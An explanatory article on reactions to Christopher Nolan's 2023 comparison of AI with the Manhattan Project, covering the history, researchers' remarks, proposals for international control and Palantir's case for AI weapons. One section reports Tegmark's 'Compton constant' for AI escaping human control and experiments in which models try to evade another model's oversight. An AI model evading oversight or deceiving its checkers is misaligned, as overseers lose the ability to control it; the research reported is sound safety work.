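# Reactions to Christopher Nolan's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project

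## What Nolan said about AI and the atomic bomb

In July 2023 the film director Christopher Nolan said that leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and means a point at which the makers of a powerful technology must face its consequences. Nolan was promoting *Oppenheimer*, his film about the physicist's life, which opened that month. People in the AI industry had compared themselves with the bomb's makers before he spoke, and many others have made the comparison since. Some treat it as a warning, and others think it is misleading. Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, used it, also in July 2023, to argue for building AI weapons.

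### Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The science behind it began in December 1938, when Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch found that a uranium nucleus had split in two (Mecklin, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Further work confirmed that such fissions could set one another off in a chain reaction and release far more energy than any conventional explosive. Many of the project's physicists had fled Nazi Germany and knew that able colleagues had stayed to work on a German bomb. General Leslie Groves headed the project. Oppenheimer, who had built up the physics programme at the University of California, Berkeley, directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

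Manhattan Project scientists carried out the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. The following month, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing as many as 200,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*. Before the test, some physicists had asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They were confident that it would not, but they could not rule it out by theory alone. Nolan said this was what first interested him in the story, in an interview rebroadcast by the public radio programme *Fresh Air* and transcribed in WHQR's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world* (2024).

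After the war, Oppenheimer and other project scientists feared that political leaders did not grasp the danger. They argued unsuccessfully for international control of nuclear technology, under a body that could inspect and restrict what states did with it. Oppenheimer also opposed plans for massive nuclear bombing, which he considered genocidal, and the development of the hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between him and secret data. Oppenheimer challenged the suspension of his security clearance but lost after 19 days of hearings. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance, which ended his government service. Mecklin reads the hearing records as showing that the key to that decision was Oppenheimer's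 opposition to the hydrogen bomb rather than disloyalty. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the commission's order and called the process flawed.

Oppenheimer's life can support different lessons, depending on whether a speaker has in mind the man who built the bomb or the man who later tried to restrain it. Nolan's film also emphasizes some parts of the story more than others. Scott Sagan, a nuclear weapons scholar, said in an interview with Stanford University (2023) that the film conveyed Oppenheimer's personal tragedy more clearly than "the political tragedy of the nuclear arms race".

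### The remarks of July and August 2023

Nolan made his best-known remarks on a panel in New York after a preview screening for the Trinity anniversary. NBCUniversal dates the event to 15 July and Quartz to Monday 17 July. Weiss's *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"* places it on the weekend, which fits the earlier date. The other panellists, none of whom works on AI, were the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli; Thom Mason, the director of the present-day Los Alamos laboratory; and Kai Bird, co-author of the biography behind the film.

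Nolan brought up AI himself when the moderator, NBC journalist Chuck Todd, asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as quantum physics advanced. Nolan said he hoped so and gave AI as an example. He said leading AI researchers "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment and were looking to the past to ask what scientists owe the world when their inventions "may have unintended consequences". Todd then asked whether people in Silicon Valley understood the implications of AI. Nolan replied, "They say that they do and that's helpful."

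In the fuller quotations in Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, Nolan complained about companies that had spent 15 years talking about algorithms without knowing what the word means. He said people in the film business who talked this way did not want to take responsibility for what the algorithm did. He found this terrifying when applied to AI, because he expected AI systems to enter military infrastructure and eventually control nuclear weapons. If people could treat such a system as separate from whoever programmed or used it, he said, "then we're doomed". Two days earlier the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had called a strike, joining Hollywood's writers, partly over the use of AI. Nolan traced both the labour dispute and the military danger to a failure to hold people accountable when technology changes.

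On 20 July, the news agency AFP published an interview with Nolan, *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan* (2023). He had probably given it before the New York panel, because AFP spoke to him while he was promoting the film in Paris, and a photograph in Fox News' *Christopher Nolan discusses AI in the film industry* shows him at the Paris premiere on 11 July. He again told AFP that AI researchers used the phrase and looked to Oppenheimer's story "for some guidance". AFP explained the phrase as a reference to the fear that the first atomic test would start an unstoppable chain reaction, whereas Nolan's own explanations concern responsibility. He gave Fox News much the same explanation and added the question of what could have been done differently.

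Nolan also told Dan Milmo of the Guardian that he doubted nuclear-style control would work for AI. On *Fresh Air* in August, he attributed the phrase to "a lot of the researchers in AI", as Michigan Public quotes him, a slightly wider group than the leading researchers he had mentioned talking to in New York. In the same interview he said unintended consequences are hard to avoid because scientists cannot map everything out in theory beforehand, and real knowledge comes from experiment. He was speaking of nuclear fallout, but the point would hold for any technology whose effects appear only in use.

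### What he claimed, and how far he took it

In these interviews, Nolan reported that AI researchers compare their position with Oppenheimer's. He also raised the idea that scientists must answer for the unintended consequences of their work, and demanded that companies not use AI to escape accountability. The three need different kinds of support, and Nolan was more committed to some than to others.

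Nolan usually presented scientists' responsibility as a question that the researchers were asking. In New York he went a little further and said that Oppenheimer's story could show "where some of those responsibilities lie", but he did not list them. Oppenheimer's life suggests several, including warning politicians, advising from inside government and pressing for international control. It also shows how little these can achieve, since the effort at international control failed and the government shut Oppenheimer out.

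Nolan explicitly demanded that companies be held accountable for their AI systems. This demand does not depend on AI resembling a bomb, and it would stand even if AI never became more dangerous than ordinary software. Nolan applied it to both film studios and nuclear arsenals. It does assume that someone can control the system. Alongside his remarks, AFP mentioned the worry that AI could escape its creators, but the danger he described on the panel was people disowning machines they had programmed and deployed. If developers lost control of a system, holding them accountable would settle who was to blame but would not stop the harm. Fear of blame might make them more careful beforehand, which is probably the most the principle could do in such a case.

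Nolan also put limits on the comparison. In New York and again to AFP, he called Oppenheimer's story a "cautionary tale" and denied that it offers easy answers. He acknowledged that many people credit nuclear weapons with bringing some stability to the world, but said he did not find this reassuring. He did not clearly choose between closed and open AI. Companies with closed models keep them on their own computers, while developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable machines can run them. Anyone applying the history of the bomb to AI would have to face that choice early, because the Manhattan Project worked in secret and its veterans later argued over how much to share. Nolan did not oppose the technology in general. In New York he called AI "already a very powerful tool" for visual effects, as Weiss reports.

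Nolan's interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that Manhattan Project scientists and engineers founded after the war, helps show how central AI was to him, because it is about nuclear danger and AI does not come up. Mecklin published it on 17 July, during the film's publicity, but the two men had met in mid-May, after a screening of film clips. Nolan's greatest worry in the interview is that politicians will come to accept small "tactical" nuclear weapons as ordinary arms, and that their use will lead to larger and larger wars. When the two men turned to current events, they discussed Russia's threats over Ukraine.

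In that interview, Nolan said that he does not make films to send a message, which is in tension with AFP's headline. He also said that the film was meant to convey the "unique and extraordinary danger of nuclear weapons". If that danger is unique, AI poses no close equivalent. He can consistently hold this view and still compare AI with the bomb if the comparison is about how scientists behave, not the size of the threat, and most of what he said about AI fits that reading. He told Mecklin that knowledge cannot be put away once people have it, which could also apply to AI, but he was talking about the bomb and his earlier film *Tenet*.

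### Whether AI researchers really spoke this way

Nolan did not name any of the researchers he had talked to, so his account needs other support. New York Times articles from the months before the film opened provide some.

The earliest case is that of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. The reporter Cade Metz had dinner with him in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in the company, and described the evening in a March 2023 profile republished by the NZ Herald (2023). Altman compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which he called a project of the scale and "level of ambition we aspire to". He paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and noted that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. He also wondered whether he was doing something good or "really bad". Nolan had not yet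 finished *Tenet*, the film he made before *Oppenheimer*, so *Oppenheimer* cannot have prompted the comparison. But Metz writes that Altman is not an AI researcher, and Altman mainly took from the history its ambition and a belief that the technology would arrive whatever anyone did.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, the mathematical systems that learn from data and underlie today's AI. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that when people used to ask him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. He no longer says this, and part of him now regrets his life's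 work. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

The third report is the closest to Nolan's account. Kevin Roose visited Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, and found its employees deeply afraid of what they were building. *Notable quotes*, a forum post, reproduces a passage in which some compared themselves to "modern-day Robert Oppenheimers" facing moral choices about a technology that could alter history. The programmer Simon Willison quoted another part of the article, about the dread Roose found there, on his blog on 13 July (Willison, 2023), two days before the New York panel. Roose's article therefore could not have drawn on what Nolan said at the panel, though publicity for the film was already widespread and may have influenced what the employees told him.

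Together, these reports make the substance of Nolan's claim believable. People at the top of the field, and staff at one of its leading companies, did see themselves in the makers of the bomb, and at least Altman and Hinton did so independently of the film. However, nobody in the three reports uses the words "Oppenheimer moment", and the reports cannot show how common the comparison was. The idea that researchers were turning to Oppenheimer for guidance on their duties fits the Anthropic employees well enough, but it fits Altman and Hinton less well. They had cited him to explain why the work went ahead, and Hinton later stopped doing so, which suggests that he no longer found the explanation good enough.

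### Nolan on AI in 2026

Nolan spoke about AI again in July 2026, mostly in relation to film-making, while promoting *The Odyssey*. Now president of the Directors Guild of America, the film directors' union, he thought AI was arriving at "exactly the wrong time" for Hollywood, according to *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026). *Christopher Nolan dispara contra la IA* (Lauber, 2026), in Uruguay's El País, reported his view that AI cannot create anything and will never replace human creativity in cinema. He saw little room for generative AI in an industry that was returning to practical effects, and TechSpot quotes him praising young people for their "immediate and harsh" judgment of "AI slop", or low-grade generated material.

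In an interview that Dawn's *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026) dates to 14 July, the French journalist Hugo Travers asked Nolan whether AI might be something that people welcome into their daily lives and that then turns into something darker. Nolan answered that AI is a Trojan horse "that everybody knows the Greeks are inside", and added that the horse is made of glass. He wanted the public to be sceptical of the technology and of the motives of those offering it, because that is how people would "get the best out of" it, in the wording of GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge*. This is close to his 2023 complaint about companies that avoid responsibility, but vaguer about what could go wrong. Сизов (2026) noted in *Режисер фільму «Одіссея» Крістофер Нолан називає штучний інтелект очевидним «троянським конем»* that Nolan did not specify the threat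 he had in mind. In the reported exchange, he mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor Oppenheimer. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* repeated his older line that summer, which came from the New York panel three years before.

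## The comparison as a warning and a case for international control

Some of those who took the comparison as a warning were responding to Nolan. *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, by Noema editor Nathan Gardels, begins with Nolan's account of his talks with AI scientists. *AI’s Oppenheimer moment?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, does the same. Others drew the same comparison without discussing his remarks. Senator Edward Markey does not name him in *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, published in Scientific American. *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper's essay on the 2024 awards in the same magazine, mentions only the film. Michael Nielsen, who has worked both on AI and at Los Alamos, spoke before a private screening and published the talk as *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*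 (2023).

Nielsen was hesitant, but the others made much the same case. The makers of a dangerous technology can see the danger early, but their influence shrinks once states take over the technology. If that is right, AI researchers should speak up now, and governments should agree on controls before an arms race begins.

### Early warnings and lost influence

The writer Jennet Conant set out much of the historical evidence in Alta before the film opened. In the spring of 1945 Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard, James Franck and other Manhattan Project scientists were already worried about what would follow the war. A group at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself and that using it on Japan would set off an arms race. The group proposed a demonstration followed by an ultimatum, and wanted to explore international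 control with strict inspections. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the forecast was good.

Oppenheimer came to this view later. In June 1945 he wrote to the secretary of war that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political problems of atomic power, and at Los Alamos he forbade Szilard's petition to the government. He changed his mind within a month of the bombings, but the government now had the weapon and could do without his advice, and President Truman dismissed him as a "cry-baby scientist".

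This history supports the claim about early warning, but it also shows that warning early may not be enough. Franck's group wrote before Hiroshima and failed anyway, because the army already controlled the project. AI researchers are better placed because most work for private companies and can resign, talk to the press or organise. Cooper cites the Google employees who in 2018 pressed the company into dropping Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to develop AI for drone targeting and surveillance.

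But people who see a danger do not always act on it. Cooper writes that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once the threat of a German bomb had passed. Rotblat later compared the work to an addiction, in which people build the device first and find the justification afterwards. Cooper thinks this describes AI research today, and she considers Rotblat and Lise Meitner, who refused to join the project, better models than Oppenheimer. Her present-day examples are weaker, because two of them, Ed Newton-Rex and Suchir Balaji, left AI companies over the use of copyrighted material in training, not over a danger comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.

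Nielsen describes meeting a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the employee mentioned having "a nice house and car" in the meantime. Nielsen calls this an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. He was nonetheless uncomfortable when the organiser asked him to connect AI with the Manhattan Project. He said he was not yet confident about which choices to recommend, and wanted first to understand how the bomb's makers had reasoned at the time. Project Ploughshares complained that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both warned of existential risk from AI without seeing themselves in Oppenheimer. It offered thin evidence for this, citing a tweet in which Altman regretted that the film would not inspire children to become physicists, and Musk's one-word agreement.

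Gardels was more concerned with what governments do to scientists. He described an "other Oppenheimer moment," in which a scientist is punished for seeking cooperation with a rival state. In June 2023 Altman had told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced AI would take the best minds from around the world, and had praised China's. Gardels feared that Washington, in an anti-China mood he likened to McCarthyism, would turn on Altman as it had turned on Oppenheimer, and that any Chinese scientist who worked with him would run the same risk at home. He held that rivalry between states would worsen AI's dangers, near or distant, so his argument does not depend on AI threatening human survival. He also included the views of researchers who think extinction extremely unlikely.

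Altman has suffered nothing comparable. The government also has less power over the head of a private company than it had over Oppenheimer, whose influence depended on a security clearance. But the pressure can work without officials punishing anyone, because researchers may stop proposing cooperation if they expect it to make them look disloyal.

Markey blamed the US government for starting the nuclear arms race in the 1940s by ignoring Oppenheimer's advice to work with its antagonists. He asked Congress to regulate AI broadly, including by passing his own bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, the danger Nolan had raised in New York. He also wanted cooperation with "allies and adversaries alike". Some of the harms he listed, such as biased lending decisions and damage to teenagers' mental health, would justify regulation whether or not AI resembles the bomb.

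Markey's history is also somewhat one-sided. In 1946 the United States did propose international control to the United Nations through the Baruch Plan, which drew on ideas Oppenheimer had helped develop. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. So a willing US government might not have been enough, and the same may be true of AI.

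### The calculation before the Trinity test

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies to follow the Manhattan Project's example by calculating a "Compton constant" before releasing any AI superior to humans in all respects, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The constant is named after Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark told the newspaper he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

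The original problem arose in 1942. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described it in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The physicist Edward Teller had asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and see Compton, then his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe did a first calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

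Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose, mainly because its electrons radiate energy away and the surrounding air is too transparent to trap it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. When unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made disaster more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but reaching the temperatures where it was smallest would have taken far larger bombs than any then under consideration. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the necessary size as more than 1,000 cubic metres, and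 adds that a further loss of energy would help prevent a chain reaction even with a bomb that large.

The probabilities in this story are much less reliable than the physics. The Guardian reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000, some 90 times higher. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball gives three in a million as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, so at least two of these figures were probably miscopied. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible".

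The written record leaves slightly more doubt than Bethe did. As The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, the 1946 report ends by leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommends further work. It is also unclear whether the physicists had worked through exactly this reasoning before the test. James Conant, Jennet Conant's grandfather, watched the explosion and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. Nolan's account, in which theory alone could not settle the question, is closer to the report's ending than to Bethe's view. Two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory settled it in 1979, when they found that igniting the ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, even if the water held twenty times its actual share of deuterium, the heavy hydrogen used in fusion weapons.

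Nobody can yet do a calculation of this kind for AI. The physicists knew what quantity they were bounding and which forces governed it, and anyone who doubted the answer could challenge a particular term. There is no equivalent equation for an AI system escaping control, which would depend on the system's abilities and aims, how people deploy it and whether it can deceive the people checking it. Engels and colleagues had AI models play simplified games in which one tried to evade another's oversight, and estimated that weaker models would often fail to oversee much stronger ones. They present this as a first step and say that estimating the constant would require more realistic tests. Expert estimates vary too widely to replace a calculation. Engels and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, and that Dario Amodei, the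 head of Anthropic, puts the probability at 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it negligible.

Tegmark's 90% is nearly three million times the figure that the Guardian attributes to Compton. The ratio means little, because Tegmark's figure is a contested judgement and the Manhattan Project probably never calculated the other one.

The paper does add that Trinity was a single test, whereas companies will release powerful AI systems repeatedly, a difference the comparison obscures. If each release carried an independent risk *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* releases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of 10% each time, that chance would drop below half by the seventh release, so even a fairly small risk per release could be unacceptable.

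Companies could still copy the physicists' method without agreeing on a probability. They could state their assumptions, use pessimistic values where they are unsure, and let outsiders check the argument before release. The physicist Percy Bridgman asked for something similar before the underwater bomb tests of 1946. He warned that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

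### Proposals for international control

The best-known proposal came from the industry, two months before Nolan's New York panel. In May 2023 Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, for the most advanced AI. The new body would cover projects above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and they wanted to exempt smaller projects. Critics replied that such an agency would entrench the large companies.

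António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. He again supported a UN role at the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July. In February 2024 Charles Oppenheimer, the physicist's grandson, backed an open letter from the Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The letter asked world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. It called for global governance of AI but did not set out a design for an agency.

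Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, applied Nolan's phrase more narrowly, to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, he called the present the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation. He wanted international rules that would keep decisions about life and death in human hands. When Project Ploughshares wrote about Nolan, governments had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations for nearly a decade and had produced only voluntary principles. Costa Rica and several other states wanted a binding agreement, outside the existing talks if necessary.

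Project Ploughshares, which supports controls, thought AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons because so much harmless commercial technology also has military uses. Ukraine, for instance, had adapted commercial computer vision for use in the war. Compliance with a rule about autonomous weapons would be especially hard to verify, since the same drone may be able to fly with or without a human making the decisions, depending on its software.

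The IAEA is also a limited precedent. It began work in 1957, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs, and most of its inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build them. An AI agency would have to begin with the American and Chinese companies that are furthest ahead. That is closer to what Oppenheimer wanted in 1946, which governments did not agree to.

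### Whether inspectors could find an AI project

Nolan doubted that nuclear-style control would work for AI, mainly because of the problem of detection. He told Milmo, of the Guardian, that international surveillance of nuclear weapons works because the weapons are so hard to build. The first ones cost $2 billion and required an enormous industrial effort across the United States, so a country attempting the same is relatively easy to spot. He did not believe that any of this applied to AI.

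The largest AI projects can now be measured from the outside. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, examined one of China's biggest AI data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They bought satellite images of the site, in Inner Mongolia, and identified the type, size and number of its cooling units. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour over a cooling tower and signs of moving fans helped show which buildings were running.

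From Huawei's chip sales, the two estimated that the three working buildings held computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The site has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or more than $30 billion at today's prices, but Horinger is a single site and far from the largest. The biggest sites are also conspicuous for the power they use. One that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

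Such measurements are rough. The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips' worth of computing, and the estimate relies on sales data and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Satellite images also cannot show whether the machines are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats imagery as one method among several for checking future AI agreements. Inspectors would also need access to the buildings or to the companies' records.

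Renting makes computing power harder to track, because the user of a data centre may be in another country. Citing the South China Morning Post, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in October 2026 that remote access to foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of a million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the estimate for Horinger. The forecast may prove too high, because the United States has since begun to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), dates the rule to 19 November. The rule works through the sellers of computing power, who have contracts and payment records for customers that satellites cannot detect.

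Nolan's objection is strongest for open-weight models. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, but once its parameters are public, anyone can copy them, and running a copy takes far less equipment. No agency could find or recall every copy, so controls would have to apply before publication. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a state that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium for each one. Nolan was therefore largely right about the spread of the most powerful systems but, at least as of 2026, wrong about their construction.

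Inspections would still need the consent of the United States and China, which neither is close to giving. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The two governments announced no inspections, limits on computing power or international agency.

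## The comparison as a reason to build AI weapons

Alex Karp agreed with the people giving these warnings that AI is dangerous and that its makers face a choice like the one the physicists faced. Unlike them, he argued in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, which the New York Times ran on 25 July 2023, that the United States should build AI weapons and that its software engineers should help (Karp, 2023).

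### Karp's essay

Karp began by writing that not even the programmers who build large language models know how or why they work, and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". By then more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp called such concerns "not unjustified" but wrote that an arms race had already begun. He thought a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates" about whether to build military AI.

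Karp then turned to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. He quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" and that violence can coerce only if the other side anticipates it. Karp concluded that democracies need force their rivals believe in, and he thought software would provide it in this century. He complained that many engineers would write algorithms to place advertisements but not software for the Marines, although they owed their success to the country the Marines defend. Besides the Google protest over Project Maven, he also cited Microsoft employees who objected to an army contract in 2019.

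Karp did want technical barriers and regulation to limit AI programs' ability to connect themselves to electrical grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. He also wanted systems that would help people and machines work together, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". He disclosed that Palantir had a stake in the debate, since American and allied agencies use its software to select targets and plan missions. He said the company's interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned".

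The argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals will not pause, for which Karp offered no evidence. Schelling's work also supports him less than the quotation suggests. Schelling held that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be spared if it complies. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin, argues that enemies can share an interest in limiting their weapons. A nuclear test shows everyone what a country can do, but Karp himself described AI's capabilities as "far less visible". A state cannot deter anyone with military software it keeps secret, but revealing its best software may help rivals to copy or counter it.

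Karp took his model of a responsible scientist from 1939, when Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter he had worked on with Leo Szilard and others. In it, Einstein urged the president to look into an atomic weapon quickly and to keep in permanent contact with the physicists. Karp was asking what scientists owe their country before a rival builds such weapons first, whereas Nolan was mostly interested in what they owe the world once their inventions have unintended consequences.

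A scientist can have both duties, and Szilard acted on both, since he later petitioned against using the bomb. But the letter's history also shows a risk in Karp's model. Einstein could point out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, which was a specific sign of German interest. The fear was reasonable, yet the German programme never came close to a bomb, and the American one carried on after Germany's defeat. Einstein said in 1947 that he would not have acted had he known that the Germans would fail. Anyone who builds a weapon because a rival may be building one should therefore keep checking what the rival is doing.

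### Replies to the essay

David Meyer answered Karp the next day in Fortune with *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (2023). He allowed that China's military AI might be advancing fast enough to justify closer ties between the US military and the technology industry, but wrote that, if so, "the knockout evidence isn't public". He warned readers about the self-interest of those asking for such ties, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose investment firm had backed a military AI company. He also warned that military ties could leave American technology companies in a difficult position if today's allies came to see the United States less favourably. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had already angered allies. Losing their goodwill would work against Karp's aim that the United States and its allies keep their advantage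 together.

Karp's financial interest does not make him wrong. Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers* (2024) compares him to a vacuum cleaner salesman who sincerely believes people need more vacuum cleaners. The article is mainly about a later speech in which Karp said that safety "means that the other person is scared", and mentions the 2023 essay only in a footnote, as another statement of the same view. Its main objection is the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself and others may see a threat and arm in turn, leaving everyone less safe. The article's example is Cuba, where the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles partly because the United States had threatened to invade.

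Karp could reply that weakness also invites attack, which is sometimes true. The security dilemma is worst when a rival cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and it is hard to tell whether software that picks targets is meant for defense or attack.

The guardrails have drawn less attention, but they may be the hardest part of Karp's proposal to keep. Hartung (2025), in the Nation article *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, expects the need for speed to sideline human operators. He quotes Frank Kendall, a former US air force secretary: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." If Kendall is right, the arms race Karp describes would weaken the human control he asks for.

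### The chart of bombs and models

The essay also included a chart comparing the growth of nuclear weapons with the growth of AI. Vice's *The People Building AI with ‘Existential Risk’ Are Really Not Getting ‘Oppenheimer’*, a wider attack on AI executives, says the chart treats 50,000 kilotons of explosive power as comparable to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

A kiloton is a unit of energy, about 4.2 trillion joules, and physicists can work out from a bomb's yield roughly how far its blast and heat will reach. Destruction rises more slowly than yield, because the distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. The largest test ever, by the Soviet Union in 1961, released about 50,000 kilotons. That was about 3,300 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb released, but it would do the same blast damage only about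 15 times as far away.

A model's parameter count measures its size and has no fixed relation to what the model can do or the harm it can cause. In 2022 Google DeepMind researchers reported that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did better on a wide range of tests than their earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. They had trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. The harm also depends on what people connect a model to, an assumption behind Karp's own guardrails.

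Karp may have meant only to compare how fast the two numbers had grown. That would be a fairer use of the chart, but the size of nuclear weapons has not been a good guide to military power. The largest nuclear test was in 1961, and the United States moved to smaller warheads as missiles became more accurate.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a new Manhattan Project its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. It wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data centre companies broad multiyear contracts, according to the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security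 Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg was also a senior adviser to Karp.

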